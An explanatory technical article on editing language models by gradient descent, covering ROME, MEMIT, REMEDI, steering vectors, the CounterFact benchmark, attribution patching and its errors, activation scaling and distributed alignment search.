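# Editing language models by gradient descent on activations and weights

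## What is changed inside the model, and how success is measured

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Training sets the model's weights, which are billions of numbers in all but the smaller models, and they stay fixed afterward. If the model completes a sentence with a false or outdated fact, its developers can train it further, but training is expensive and can change much more than that fact. In 2022 and 2023, several research groups worked on more targeted methods. They chose a vector that the model computes while producing an answer, and used gradient descent, the same procedure used in training, to find a replacement that would lead to a different answer. Some of these methods use the replacement only during that run, while others then change the weights to make its effect permanent.

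Researchers edit models both to correct facts and to test claims about where information is stored. Anyone who claims that a certain part of a network holds a certain piece of information can change that part and check whether the output changes as expected. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, presented their editor ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) as a tool for understanding how a model stores knowledge. It changes one fact at a time, and they did not intend it for large-scale use.

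### One prompt on its way through the model

Their running example is the location of the Space Needle, the observation tower in Seattle. A fact of this kind has a subject (Space Needle), a relation (is in the city of) and an object (Seattle). The prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to fill in the object.

The models in question are transformers, and a transformer does not work on words directly. A tokeniser cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up a vector for each token, its embedding, and adds another vector for the token's position. In GPT-2 XL, the model of 1.5 billion parameters on which Meng and colleagues ran most of their experiments, each of these vectors has 1,600 entries. The vectors then pass through 48 layers, and each layer adds two contributions to each vector:

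$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is what the attention part of the layer adds, and $m$ is what the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) part adds. An activation is any vector the model computes at one layer for one token. The running total $h$ is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, an early layer's contribution is still in the sum at the end unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

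Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between tokens, and it moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. When the model processes "Needle", it can draw on "The Space" but not on "is in the city of", which comes later. The activation at the subject's last token therefore cannot depend on the question that follows. An edit at that token has to supply a property of the Space Needle that attention can carry to later tokens, however the question is worded.

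The MLP layer handles each token separately, by means of two weight matrices:

$$m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}\,\sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(a_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)})\big)$$

The function $\gamma$ rescales the incoming vector, $W_{fc}$ turns it into a longer one, $\sigma$ suppresses the negative entries, and $W_{proj}$ brings the result back to the length of the residual stream. ROME and its successors treat the second matrix as a memory. On this view the input to $W_{proj}$ is a key, which identifies the subject, and the output is the value that the layer stores under that key, a vector that carries properties of the subject. (Attention has keys and values too, but they are unrelated to these.)

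After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token, "of", into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For this prompt, "Seattle" has the highest probability.

The model's weights are the entries of $W_{fc}$, $W_{proj}$ and the other matrices, and they are the same for every prompt. The model computes activations for each prompt and then discards them. An activation edit changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. A weight edit changes the matrices, so it stays in place for every later prompt.

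The simplest activation edit is patching, which needs no optimisation. Researchers copy an activation from one run of the model into another and see how the output changes. Meng and colleagues used patching to look for where a model recalls a fact, in a procedure they called causal tracing. They first ran the intact prompt and recorded every activation. They then ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, which leaves the model with little information about what the sentence concerns. Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. Finally, they kept the noise but restored one recorded activation, at a single token and layer, and measured how much of the lost probability returned. The more that returns, the more that activation matters for getting from the subject to the answer.

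Patching can only insert vectors that the model has already computed for some input. To make the model answer "Paris" to the Space Needle prompt, one could patch in an activation from a sentence about the Louvre, but other properties of the Louvre would probably carry over too. Gradient descent can instead construct a vector that no input has produced.

### What gradient descent adjusts

Gradient descent needs a loss, a single number that falls as the output approaches what one wants. If the aim is to have the model complete the prompt with "Paris", a natural loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of "Paris". It stands at 4.6 when that probability is 1%, and at 0.03 when it is 97%. The gradient gives, for each adjustable number, how the loss would respond to a slight increase in that number. One moves all the adjustable numbers a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,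 runs the model again, and repeats. With $x$ for the adjustable numbers and $\alpha$ for the size of the step, each round is

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x}$$

The formula does not specify what $x$ is. In ordinary training, and in the further training known as fine-tuning, $x$ is the weights. Meng and colleagues used fine-tuning as a baseline for ROME: they adjusted the second MLP matrix of one layer until the loss reached 0.03. In a constrained version, they also kept every weight within a narrow range around its original value. One such matrix holds millions of numbers, while the loss concerns a single prompt, so many different changes to the matrix will lower the loss enough. The loss does not penalize those that alter the answers to other prompts.

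An activation can also take the place of $x$. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tried this on Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer they had trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They first trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the state of each square from the vector the model computes for the latest move. They then held the weights of both the model and the probe fixed and ran gradient descent on that vector until the probe gave the desired reading. The loss measured how far the probe's reading was from the board they wanted.

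The variable $x$ can also be a new vector that researchers add to the model's activations. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) started with a random vector, added it inside a small GPT-2 model with frozen weights, and adjusted it until the model produced one chosen sentence word for word, prompted only by a start-of-sentence marker. They called the result a steering vector. The search adjusted at most 768 numbers, while the model has 117 million parameters.

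ROME uses gradient descent to find a vector while all the weights stay fixed. It then uses a formula to calculate the change to $W_{proj}$ that makes the layer itself output that vector. ROME therefore makes a lasting edit to the weights without running gradient descent on them.

### The four choices behind each method

Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, built REMEDI, which converts an attribute stated in plain English, such as "plays the oboe", into a vector and adds it to the activation of a person or thing in the prompt. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which extends ROME to thousands of facts at a time. Designers of editing methods have to decide where in the model to act, what to optimise, which loss to use, and whether the change should last.

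| Method | Where it acts | What gradient descent adjusts | Loss | Does the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT intervention, Li and colleagues | Latest move; layer 4 and each later layer in turn | The activation itself | Mismatch between the probe's reading and the desired board | No, one run only |
| REMEDI, Hernandez and colleagues | One token of the entity, one layer | A matrix and a vector that turn the attribute's activation into an addition to the entity's | Improbability of the target text, plus penalties for the old association and for changes at the tokens in between | No, though the trained map is reusable |
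| ROME, Meng and colleagues | Last subject token, one MLP layer (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL) | A value that stands in for the MLP layer's output | Improbability of the new object, plus a penalty for changes in what the subject is | Yes, in one weight matrix |
| MEMIT, Meng and colleagues | Last subject token, a range of MLP layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J) | A vector added to the residual stream at the last layer of the range | Improbability of the new object | Yes, in one matrix per layer of the range |

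None of the four methods uses gradient descent to choose where to edit the model. Li and colleagues tried several starting layers and kept the one that worked best, while Hernandez and colleagues set the layer by hand as a hyperparameter. ROME and MEMIT rely on causal tracing for this choice.

The loss determines what a successful edit can show. In Othello-GPT, the loss depends only on the probe's output, not on the model's move predictions. When the predicted moves nevertheless change to suit the altered board, this shows that the model uses the information the probe reads. The other three methods put the desired output directly in the loss. If the model then gives this output on the same prompt, that shows little more than that the optimisation worked, so the evidence has to come from prompts that were not used in the loss. Hernandez and colleagues still trained their map on the model's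 output rather than a classifier's, because a probe can succeed on information that is present in an activation but has no influence on the text.

A loss that only rewards the new object can also lead to crude solutions, such as a vector that produces "Paris" after any words. The additional terms in the table guard against these. While ROME's optimiser raises the probability of "Paris" after the Space Needle prompt, it also keeps the predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to those of the unedited model, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. REMEDI applies the same measure to the tokens between the entity and the answer. MEMIT's formula has no such term, but its implementation caps the length of the added vector.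 For GPT-J, the cap is three quarters of the length of the original activation.

An activation edit can damage only the text produced in the run where it is made, because the model itself doesn't change. ROME and MEMIT rewrite matrices that the model uses for every later prompt, so they can also damage its answers about towers, cities and people that the edit wasn't meant to affect. Researchers developed the tests for weight editors with this risk in mind.

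### Optimisation and vector arithmetic

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, divided interventions in language models into two broad categories. Approaches in the first often use optimisation, such as gradient descent, to locate and alter activations. They listed the Othello-GPT intervention, ROME, MEMIT, REMEDI and a 2023 paper by Hase, Bansal and colleagues, *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, in this category. Interventions in the second typically apply linear arithmetic when the model runs. Their examples were vectors for truthfulness, the "task vectors" of Ilharco and colleagues, and steering vectors, including those of Subramani and colleagues.

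The activations of Othello-GPT contain directions that stand for "my disc", "your disc" and "empty". A single addition can change the state of a square, $x' = x + \alpha p$, where $x$ is the activation, $p$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. The earlier intervention needed several rounds of gradient descent for the same effect. Addition takes less computation and is easier to interpret, but someone must first find the right direction. Gradient descent doesn't need a known direction, so it may produce a vector that nobody can explain.

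This division sorts papers only loosely, though. ROME uses gradients to find the value it writes, but it chooses the layer by causal tracing, which is a form of patching, and it changes a weight matrix. Hase and colleagues test editors but propose none of their own. Subramani and colleagues appear under arithmetic, but their paper also belongs under gradient descent, because they found each steering vector by a separate gradient descent. They then averaged the vectors of 100 positive sentences and 100 negative ones from Yelp reviews separately, took the difference, and added it to the vector of another sentence to reverse its sentiment. Task vectors are differences between weights before and after fine-tuning, so adding one edits weights rather than activations.

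Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, arranged much of the same literature in a grid, which works better. Its columns show whether a method acts on weights or activations, and its rows show how the method obtains the vector. ROME and the steering vectors of Subramani and colleagues share a row, since both come from a gradient search, but are in different columns. Turner and colleagues' own method, ActAdd, obtains its vector by arithmetic. They run the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtract one set of activations from the other, multiply by a constant and add the result to the activations for a new prompt. The grid misplaces REMEDI among gradient searches that run anew for each query. Hernandez and colleagues train their map once, on thousands of examples in their main experiments, and each new edit then takes one matrix multiplication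 and an addition.

Almost all editing methods use optimisation at some stage. For example, the directions that Nanda and colleagues add come from a linear probe trained by gradient descent. It is therefore more informative to classify methods by what they optimise, and by whether they do so once in advance or again for every edit.

### CounterFact and its scores

These papers report results on different scales. Li and colleagues counted wrong and missing moves in the model's predictions, while Subramani and colleagues measured how closely a generated sentence matched its target. Methods that edit weights did come to share a benchmark, CounterFact, a test set of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues introduced together with ROME.

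Each record asks for a false fact, such as that Gazi University has its headquarters in Glasgow rather than Ankara. The benchmark uses false facts because earlier tests often asked editing methods to insert facts to which the model already assigned a high probability, which makes editing look easier than it is. A model that outputs "Glasgow" here is very unlikely to have learned it in training. Each record contains the prompt for the edit, two paraphrases (such as "Gazi University is headquartered in") and ten neighbourhood prompts about other subjects for which the old object is correct, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, which has its headquarters in Ankara. Meng and colleagues found these subjects by querying WikiData for entities with the same relation and object. They expected such subjects to have activations close to that of the edited subject, and therefore to be affected first if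 an edit changes more than its target.

Write $o^*$ for the new object and $o^c$ for the correct one. Three scores follow, each a percentage:

- **Efficacy** is the share of records in which $o^*$ is more probable than $o^c$ after the edit, on the prompt for which the editor made it.
- **The paraphrase score** applies the same comparison to the rephrased prompts, and measures generalisation.
- **The neighbourhood score** is the share of neighbourhood prompts on which $o^c$ is still more probable than $o^*$. It measures specificity.

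The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, that is, three divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For ROME on GPT-2 XL the values are 100.0, 96.4 and 75.4:

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{100.0}+\frac{1}{96.4}+\frac{1}{75.4}} = \frac{3}{0.01000+0.01037+0.01326} \approx 89.2$$

An ordinary average would give 90.6, so the choice of mean hardly matters here. It matters a great deal when one score is low. MEND, an editor in which a second network (a hypernetwork) learns to predict the weight changes, scored 100.0 on efficacy, 97.0 on paraphrases and 5.5 on neighbours after training on CounterFact itself. The ordinary average of these scores is 67.5, while the harmonic mean that Meng and colleagues report is 14.9. A model that answered "Glasgow" to everything would score 100 on efficacy and paraphrases but 0 on neighbours, which would make its overall score 0.

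The scores should be compared with those of the unedited model. GPT-2 XL gets some neighbours wrong before any edit, so its neighbourhood score starts at 78.1. ROME's 75.4 is therefore a loss of 2.7 points, not nearly 25. An editor with perfect efficacy and paraphrase scores that left every neighbour unchanged would score about 91.5 overall on this model, so 89.2 is closer to the practical ceiling than it looks.

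Efficacy also starts above zero, because the unedited GPT-2 XL already ranks the false object above the true one in 22.2% of the records. The score compares only these two objects. If a model edited to replace "Seattle" with "Paris" gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2%, "Seattle" 0.1% and "Tacoma" 60%, the edit counts as a complete success, although the model will almost never write "Paris". To catch such cases, Meng and colleagues also report the average difference between the probabilities of the new and true objects. On paraphrases, ROME succeeds 96.4% of the time, and the new object leads by 62.7 percentage points on average. MEND in its original form succeeds 65.4% of the time with an average lead of 12.2 points, so many of its successes must be narrow.

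Comparing the probabilities of two candidates can also give a misleading score when an editor breaks the model. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues applied ROME to GPT-J 10,000 times in succession and obtained scores of 50.2, 50.4 and 50.2, as expected if the model no longer distinguishes the two objects and ranks one above the other at random. The overall score is 50.3, more than twice the 22.4 of the unedited GPT-J, whose efficacy is low because it still assigns higher probability to the true facts. A middling overall score can therefore mean either a moderately good editor or a ruined model, and readers need the separate scores or samples of the model's text to distinguish the two.

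The neighbourhood prompts also cover only one kind of side effect. They test whether the edited model still places other institutions in Ankara, but not whether it still treats Gazi University as a university. Meng and colleagues noticed changes of this second kind when they read the output of edited models. They called them essence drift and remarked that they are hard to detect numerically.

### What the older test missed

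Before CounterFact, researchers mostly tested editors on zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction), a set of questions with true answers. One record contains a question about the year the Panzer 58 tank entered service, a rewording of that question, and an unrelated question about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off, a strike in Australia. Scoring is stricter than in CounterFact in one respect, because an edit succeeds only if the right answer is the most probable of all possible answers. Specificity is the share of unrelated questions that the model answers correctly after the edit.

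The following figures from Meng and colleagues, obtained on GPT-2 XL, show specificity on zsRE alongside the neighbourhood score on CounterFact. KE (Knowledge Editor) is another hypernetwork.

| Editor | zsRE specificity | CounterFact neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 24.2 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 23.2 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 23.4 | 70.3 |
| KE | 24.9 | 30.9 |
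| MEND | 24.1 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 24.2 | 75.4 |

On zsRE, all five editors appear harmless, and KE appears to improve the model slightly, but on CounterFact, KE lowers the neighbourhood score from 78.1 to 30.9. The two columns measure different things, so each figure is best compared with the one at the top of its own column.

Meng and colleagues explain this by noting that zsRE draws its control questions at random from a vast range of possible facts, while an edit is most likely to disturb subjects that resemble the edited one. Editing a fact about a Swiss tank, for example, is unlikely to change the model's answer about the date of an Australian strike. The low starting point must also contribute, because GPT-2 XL answers only 24.2% of the control questions correctly before any edit, and an edit cannot lower the score on the rest.

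The zsRE specificity score does detect widespread damage to a model. For GPT-J, it fell from 27.0 before editing to 0.9 after 10,000 successive ROME edits. But it can miss damage limited to facts closely related to the edited ones, so a good score is weak evidence that an edit changed only what it was meant to change.

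## Using gradients to find which parts of a model to change

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to choose ROME's layer, requires a separate run of the model for every activation it tests. For a ten-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the residual stream alone takes 480 runs. Each MLP layer has 6,400 neurons between its two matrices, so testing those one by one would take more than 300,000 runs per token. Gradients take much less computation, because one backward pass, the computation that yields gradients in training, gives the derivative of the output with respect to every activation at once. Researchers have used these derivatives to score the parts of a model, to learn how far to strengthen or weaken each part, and to search for a direction inside an activation that carries one piece of information.

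### Estimating a patch from its gradient

Suppose that an activation has the value $a$ in one run and $a+\delta$ in another. Let $M$ be a number read from the model's output, such as the log-probability of "Seattle". Patching measures the true effect of the swap, $\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$. Attribution patching estimates it as the gradient times the difference between the two activations:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

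Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that two forward passes for the activations and one backward pass for the gradients cover every component of the model for a given pair of prompts.

The formula assumes that $M$ keeps changing at its initial rate from $a$ to $a+\delta$. Suppose $M$ is the output of a single unit, $s(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, which rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. If the patch moves $a$ from 0 to 0.2, the gradient at the start is 0.25, so the estimated change is 0.050. The output rises from 0.500 to 0.550, so the estimate is correct to three decimal places.

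Now let the unit start at $a = 6$, where it is saturated and outputs 0.998. The patch moves $a$ to 0. The gradient at $a = 6$ is only 0.0025, so the estimated change in output is $0.0025 \times (-6) = -0.015$. The output actually falls to 0.5, a change of $-0.498$. The estimate is about 34 times too small, and anyone who ranked components by it would probably discard this unit.

Integrated gradients repair this by taking the gradient at several points along the way and averaging:

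$$\hat\Delta_{IG} = \delta \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_a M\Big(a + \tfrac{t-0.5}{T}\,\delta\Big)$$

With $T = 5$, the estimate for the saturated unit is $-0.498$, as it should be, but it requires five gradients instead of one. The 0.5 in the formula places each sample in the middle of its step. According to *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), the error then shrinks as $1/T^2$, whereas with samples at the ends of the steps it shrinks only as $1/T$.

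### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues applied integrated gradients to stored facts in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). Their models fill in a masked word, and they scored the neurons between the two MLP matrices at the position of that word. Write $P(w)$ for the probability of the correct answer when one neuron's activation is set to $w$, and $\bar w$ for the value that the model computes by itself. The neuron's score is

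$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

Neurons that score above a threshold are the candidates for "knowledge neurons" of that fact.

For a single neuron, the integral equals $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, so one extra run with the neuron switched off would give the same number. Integration saves work only if many neurons move along the path together. The scores then divide up the neurons' joint effect and no longer measure the effect each would have alone.

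Zero is also a questionable baseline, because a neuron may never take that value on real text. Kramár and colleagues exclude such values from their definition of patching for that reason. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) describes a later version of the score that measures the change from a chosen baseline instead of zero.

Editing guided by attribution scores did poorly in the ROME paper. Meng and colleagues included Knowledge Neurons as a baseline on CounterFact, where it reached an overall score of 35.6, compared with 30.5 for the unedited GPT-2 XL and 89.2 for ROME. The overall score is the harmonic mean of three scores, so at least one of them was no higher than 35.6. A crude change to the weights of well-chosen neurons could produce the same figure, so this result doesn't show how much of the poor performance comes from the choice of neurons and how much from the way the editor rewrites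 them.

### How far off the estimates are in language models

In the saturated example, the unit itself caused the error, but in a transformer the cause usually lies later in the network. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, showed that the leading term of the error is $\frac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the activation. This term describes how the gradient changes along the patch, and it depends on every layer that follows. The curvature of the patched neuron alone was almost uncorrelated with it ($r = 0.04$).

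They turned the term into a warning sign that requires no patching:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

The estimate is probably sound when $\tilde R$ is close to zero, but the error may be as large as the estimate when $\tilde R$ is near 1. In the example above, $\tilde R$ is 0 for the small patch and 3.0 for the saturated unit, correctly indicating that the second estimate is unreliable. Adding the missing term to that estimate gives $-0.059$, which is still far from $-0.498$. For patches this large, Zhang and Wang divide the path into several steps and correct each one.

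On Pythia-410M, a model of 410 million parameters, a cut-off of 0.3 on the score caught 89% of the components whose estimates were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The score is therefore better for choosing which estimates to check than for judging whether they are accurate. In GPT-2, attribution patching missed the importance of one attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer). It underestimated the head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, when its true effect ranked seventh.

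The gradient estimate was least reliable on factual prompts, which is a problem for anyone who wants to edit facts. For the five components with the largest true effects, Zhang and Wang measured the average error as a share of the range of true effects. Across the five models they tested, this error was 42% to 69% on factual completion and 7% to 44% on two other tasks, identifying which of two people receives an object and comparing numbers. Their multi-step correction cut the error in Llama-3.1-8B from 19.8% to 3.5% on the recipient task, but only from 53.2% to 48.7% on factual completion.

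In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared gradient estimates with measured effects for the connections between components and found only a weak match ($R^2 = 0.27$). In the outliers they examined, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial gradient exaggerated the effect. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports no significant correlation between estimated and measured effects ($r = 0.089$) in one model that converts images and instructions into robot movements. For one kind of altered instruction, the estimate had the wrong sign.

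The errors are systematic, which makes them easier to correct. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives a GPT-2 example in which four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and each component's error tended to have the same sign across prompts. The paper's method measures the errors on some prompts by actually patching components, then uses them to correct the estimates on other prompts. On factual completion, this lowered the error in each component's average effect by 75% to 79%. That gain applies to averages over many prompts, but an editor usually works on one fact at a time. On a single prompt, with MLP neurons and equal compute, the correction lowered the error by at most 26%.

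### SCAN, an editor that selects features by attribution

*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor based on the same kind of score. It scores the units of transcoders instead of neurons, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Transcoders are auxiliary networks trained to reproduce the output of an MLP layer with only a few units active at a time. These units are called features, and ideally each stands for one concept.

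To edit a fact, they run the prompt and record which features are active. The influence of a feature $u$ on a later feature $v$ is the gradient of $v$'s activation with respect to $u$'s, multiplied by $u$'s activation $z_u$. This is attribution patching with zero as the second value. Influence can also pass through intermediate features, so they collect the direct scores in a matrix $A$ and add up paths of every length:

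$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

SCAN discards weak connections and keeps the features active at the subject's last token. Gradient descent then adjusts these features' output vectors until the model gives the new object. The language model's own weights don't change. SCAN stores the adjusted vectors, and when a later prompt activates a sufficiently similar set of features, it adds the resulting difference to the model's activations.

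Keeping only the features at the subject's last token was essential. Without this filter, the attribution scores mostly identified what the model needs for any question of the same type. For example, the attribution graphs for "The mother tongue of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes is" and "Arend Lijphart is a native speaker of" shared features for languages in general, which influence the answer but have nothing to do with Stieltjes in particular. Liu and colleagues tested how well the selected features could match a prompt to its paraphrase. In Qwen3-8B, 42% of decisions were correct with all selected features and 99% with only those at the subject's last token.

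After 1,000 successive edits to Llama-3.1-8B on CounterFact, SCAN scored 100 on efficacy, 86.7 on generalisation and 95.1 on specificity. AlphaEdit, which changes weights in directions chosen to preserve other knowledge, scored 97.7, 39.6 and 45.9. SCAN also kept its performance on six general benchmarks through 3,000 edits. This is partly expected, because a prompt that doesn't trigger a stored edit goes through the original model. Much of SCAN's advantage may come from this trigger rather than from the attribution scores, and the comparison with AlphaEdit doesn't separate their effects. The trigger also adds computation, because Liu and colleagues compute an attribution graph for each test prompt to decide whether an edit applies.

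### Learning a scale for each activation

An attribution score describes one component at a time. An alternative is to place an adjustable number at every location and let gradient descent set them all together. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, multiply each activation by a learned factor:

$$\tilde h = h\,(1 + \beta\alpha)$$

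Each layer and token has a separate $\alpha$, but they all share one adjustable $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$, the model runs as usual. At $\beta = 1$, it should favor the correct answer, and at $\beta = -1$, the wrong one. One prompt states that the capital of Germany is Paris and then asks for the capital of Germany, so "Berlin" and "Paris" are competing answers.

Let $d^{+}$ be the logit of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one at $\beta = 1$, and $d^{-}$ the same difference at $\beta = -1$. (Logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities.) Let $p$, $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ be the model's predictions without the intervention and with it in each direction. Written as a loss for one prompt, the objective is

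$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} ={}& \max(0,\,m-d^{+}) + \max(0,\,m+d^{-})\\ &+ \lambda_F\big[D_{KL}(p^{+}\,\|\,p) + D_{KL}(p^{-}\,\|\,p)\big] + \lambda_M\sum|\alpha|\end{aligned}$$

The first line measures effectiveness and reaches zero once each answer leads by the margin $m$ in its own direction. The bracket measures faithfulness, which Stoehr and colleagues define as not affecting tokens other than the two answers. However, the divergence in the bracket covers the entire vocabulary, including the two answers, so it also penalizes the change needed to reduce the first line. The last sum encourages minimality by pushing most factors towards zero, so only a few locations remain. The weights $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_M$ balance the three terms, and Stoehr and colleagues tried many combinations.

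Each step of the search requires a forward and a backward pass through the model, but the method learns few parameters. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, with one location per layer and token, it learns 912 factors, whereas learning a steering vector at each location would take 1,459,200 numbers. The result is also easier to read as a map of which parts to change, because the factors can only strengthen, weaken or reverse what an activation already contains.

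Stoehr and colleagues found a further reason to prefer such maps. When they fitted steering vectors to the same prompt five times, the vectors pointed in different directions each time, but the pattern of where they changed most in length was more stable. Gradient descent could therefore be used to find where to intervene fairly repeatably.

A map like this fails if it works only for the prompts that produced it. The following results are for the capital-city task with GPT-2 Small, where an effectiveness score of 0 is perfect and lower scores are worse.

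| Method | Training prompts | New prompts, same wording | New prompts, different wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling factors | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| Steering vectors | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| Factors computed from the activation | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

The last row shows a variant in which a small learned function computes each factor from the activation itself, so it can handle prompts of any length. Under these settings, plain factors were less effective than vectors even on the training prompts, although over the full range of settings Stoehr and colleagues found the two methods comparable in effectiveness and faithfulness. All three methods did much worse when the wording changed. Stoehr and colleagues tested only two artificial tasks, on models of at most 1.5 billion parameters.

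### Learning which direction to swap

Scaling treats each activation as a unit, but one activation can carry several pieces of information, which may not correspond to single neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for the direction, or set of directions, that carries one piece of information.

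The search starts from a causal model, a simple algorithm that the network might be implementing. A small example from their paper computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$" for inputs of 0 or 1. The network has two hidden neurons:

$$\begin{aligned} h_1 &= x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ\\ h_2 &= x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ \end{aligned}$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive, which happens only when both inputs are 1. To test whether $h_1$ represents the first input, we can run the network on $(0,1)$ and replace $h_1$ with its value from a run on $(1,1)$. If $h_1$ represented the first input, the answer should be "true". But the sum is $0.598 + 0.940 - 1.8 = -0.26$, so the answer is "false".

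The pair $(h_1, h_2)$ contains the information, but rotated by 20°. Rotating it back gives exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping $x_1$ and rotating forward again gives $0.598 + 1.282 - 1.8 = 0.08$, and the answer is "true".

In a larger network, nobody knows the angle in advance, so DAS trains a rotation matrix $R$. With $h_b$ for the activation in the base run, $h_s$ for that in the source run, and $D$ for a diagonal matrix with ones at the coordinates to swap and zeros elsewhere, the new activation is

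$$h' = R^{\top}\big((I-D)\,R\,h_b + D\,R\,h_s\big)$$

The causal model predicts the output $y^*$ that should follow from the swap. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{b,s}\log p\big(y^* \mid b,\; h \leftarrow h'\big)$$

over many pairs of inputs, with the network's weights frozen. The usual score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted output, known as interchange intervention accuracy.

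Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network to classify whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. Their causal model first determines whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, the best rotation DAS found made every swap produce the output the causal model predicted. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. DAS stayed between 49% and 52% under a different causal model, in which the layer only stores the first object, so it did not confirm every hypothesis. These results are from the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs.

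In a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, Geiger and colleagues found a set of 256 directions that behaved exactly like a variable for "the first word entails the second". This perfect score did not settle what the network represented, because a second rotation split most of the set into separate representations of the two words, with 98% accuracy. The network had apparently stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

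The computation required limits how widely one can search. A full rotation of BERT's 768-entry activations has 294,528 free parameters, so Geiger and colleagues examined only one token. They also chose the layer and the number of swapped coordinates by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes the need to choose the number of coordinates by replacing the ones and zeros in $D$ with a learned mask of values between 0 and 1, which gradient descent adjusts along with the rotation.

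Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks, which answer the equality task at chance. DAS could not raise the accuracy of the swaps in small networks, but accuracy rose when the hidden layer was made far wider than the 16-entry input. The wider layer gave DAS enough random features to choose from that it could steer the network without any training.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

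*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses the algebra of the swap to argue that trained networks may offer similar opportunities. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the two runs, but no later layer uses it. The second affects the output but has the same value in both runs. Let the source activation be $(2,0)$ and the base activation $(-2,0)$. Swapping the entire activation changes only the first coordinate, so it has no effect on the output.

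Now swap along the diagonal $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ instead. The two activations differ by $4/\sqrt2$ in this direction, so the base activation becomes

$$(-2,0) + \frac{4}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0,2)$$

The second coordinate is now 2, a value it had in neither run, and the output changes. A search that rewards changes in the output will favour this diagonal, although the model never uses it to pass on the information. Makelov and colleagues call the second coordinate a dormant direction.

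This can easily happen with the neurons inside an MLP layer. In GPT-2 XL, $W_{proj}$ turns 6,400 numbers into 1,600, so at least 4,800 dimensions of its input don't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues studied a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. They found a direction in an MLP layer that appeared to carry the position of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They did not reject DAS altogether. In the residual stream, which they considered less prone to the problem, they found a direction for the same information and confirmed its role with further experiments.

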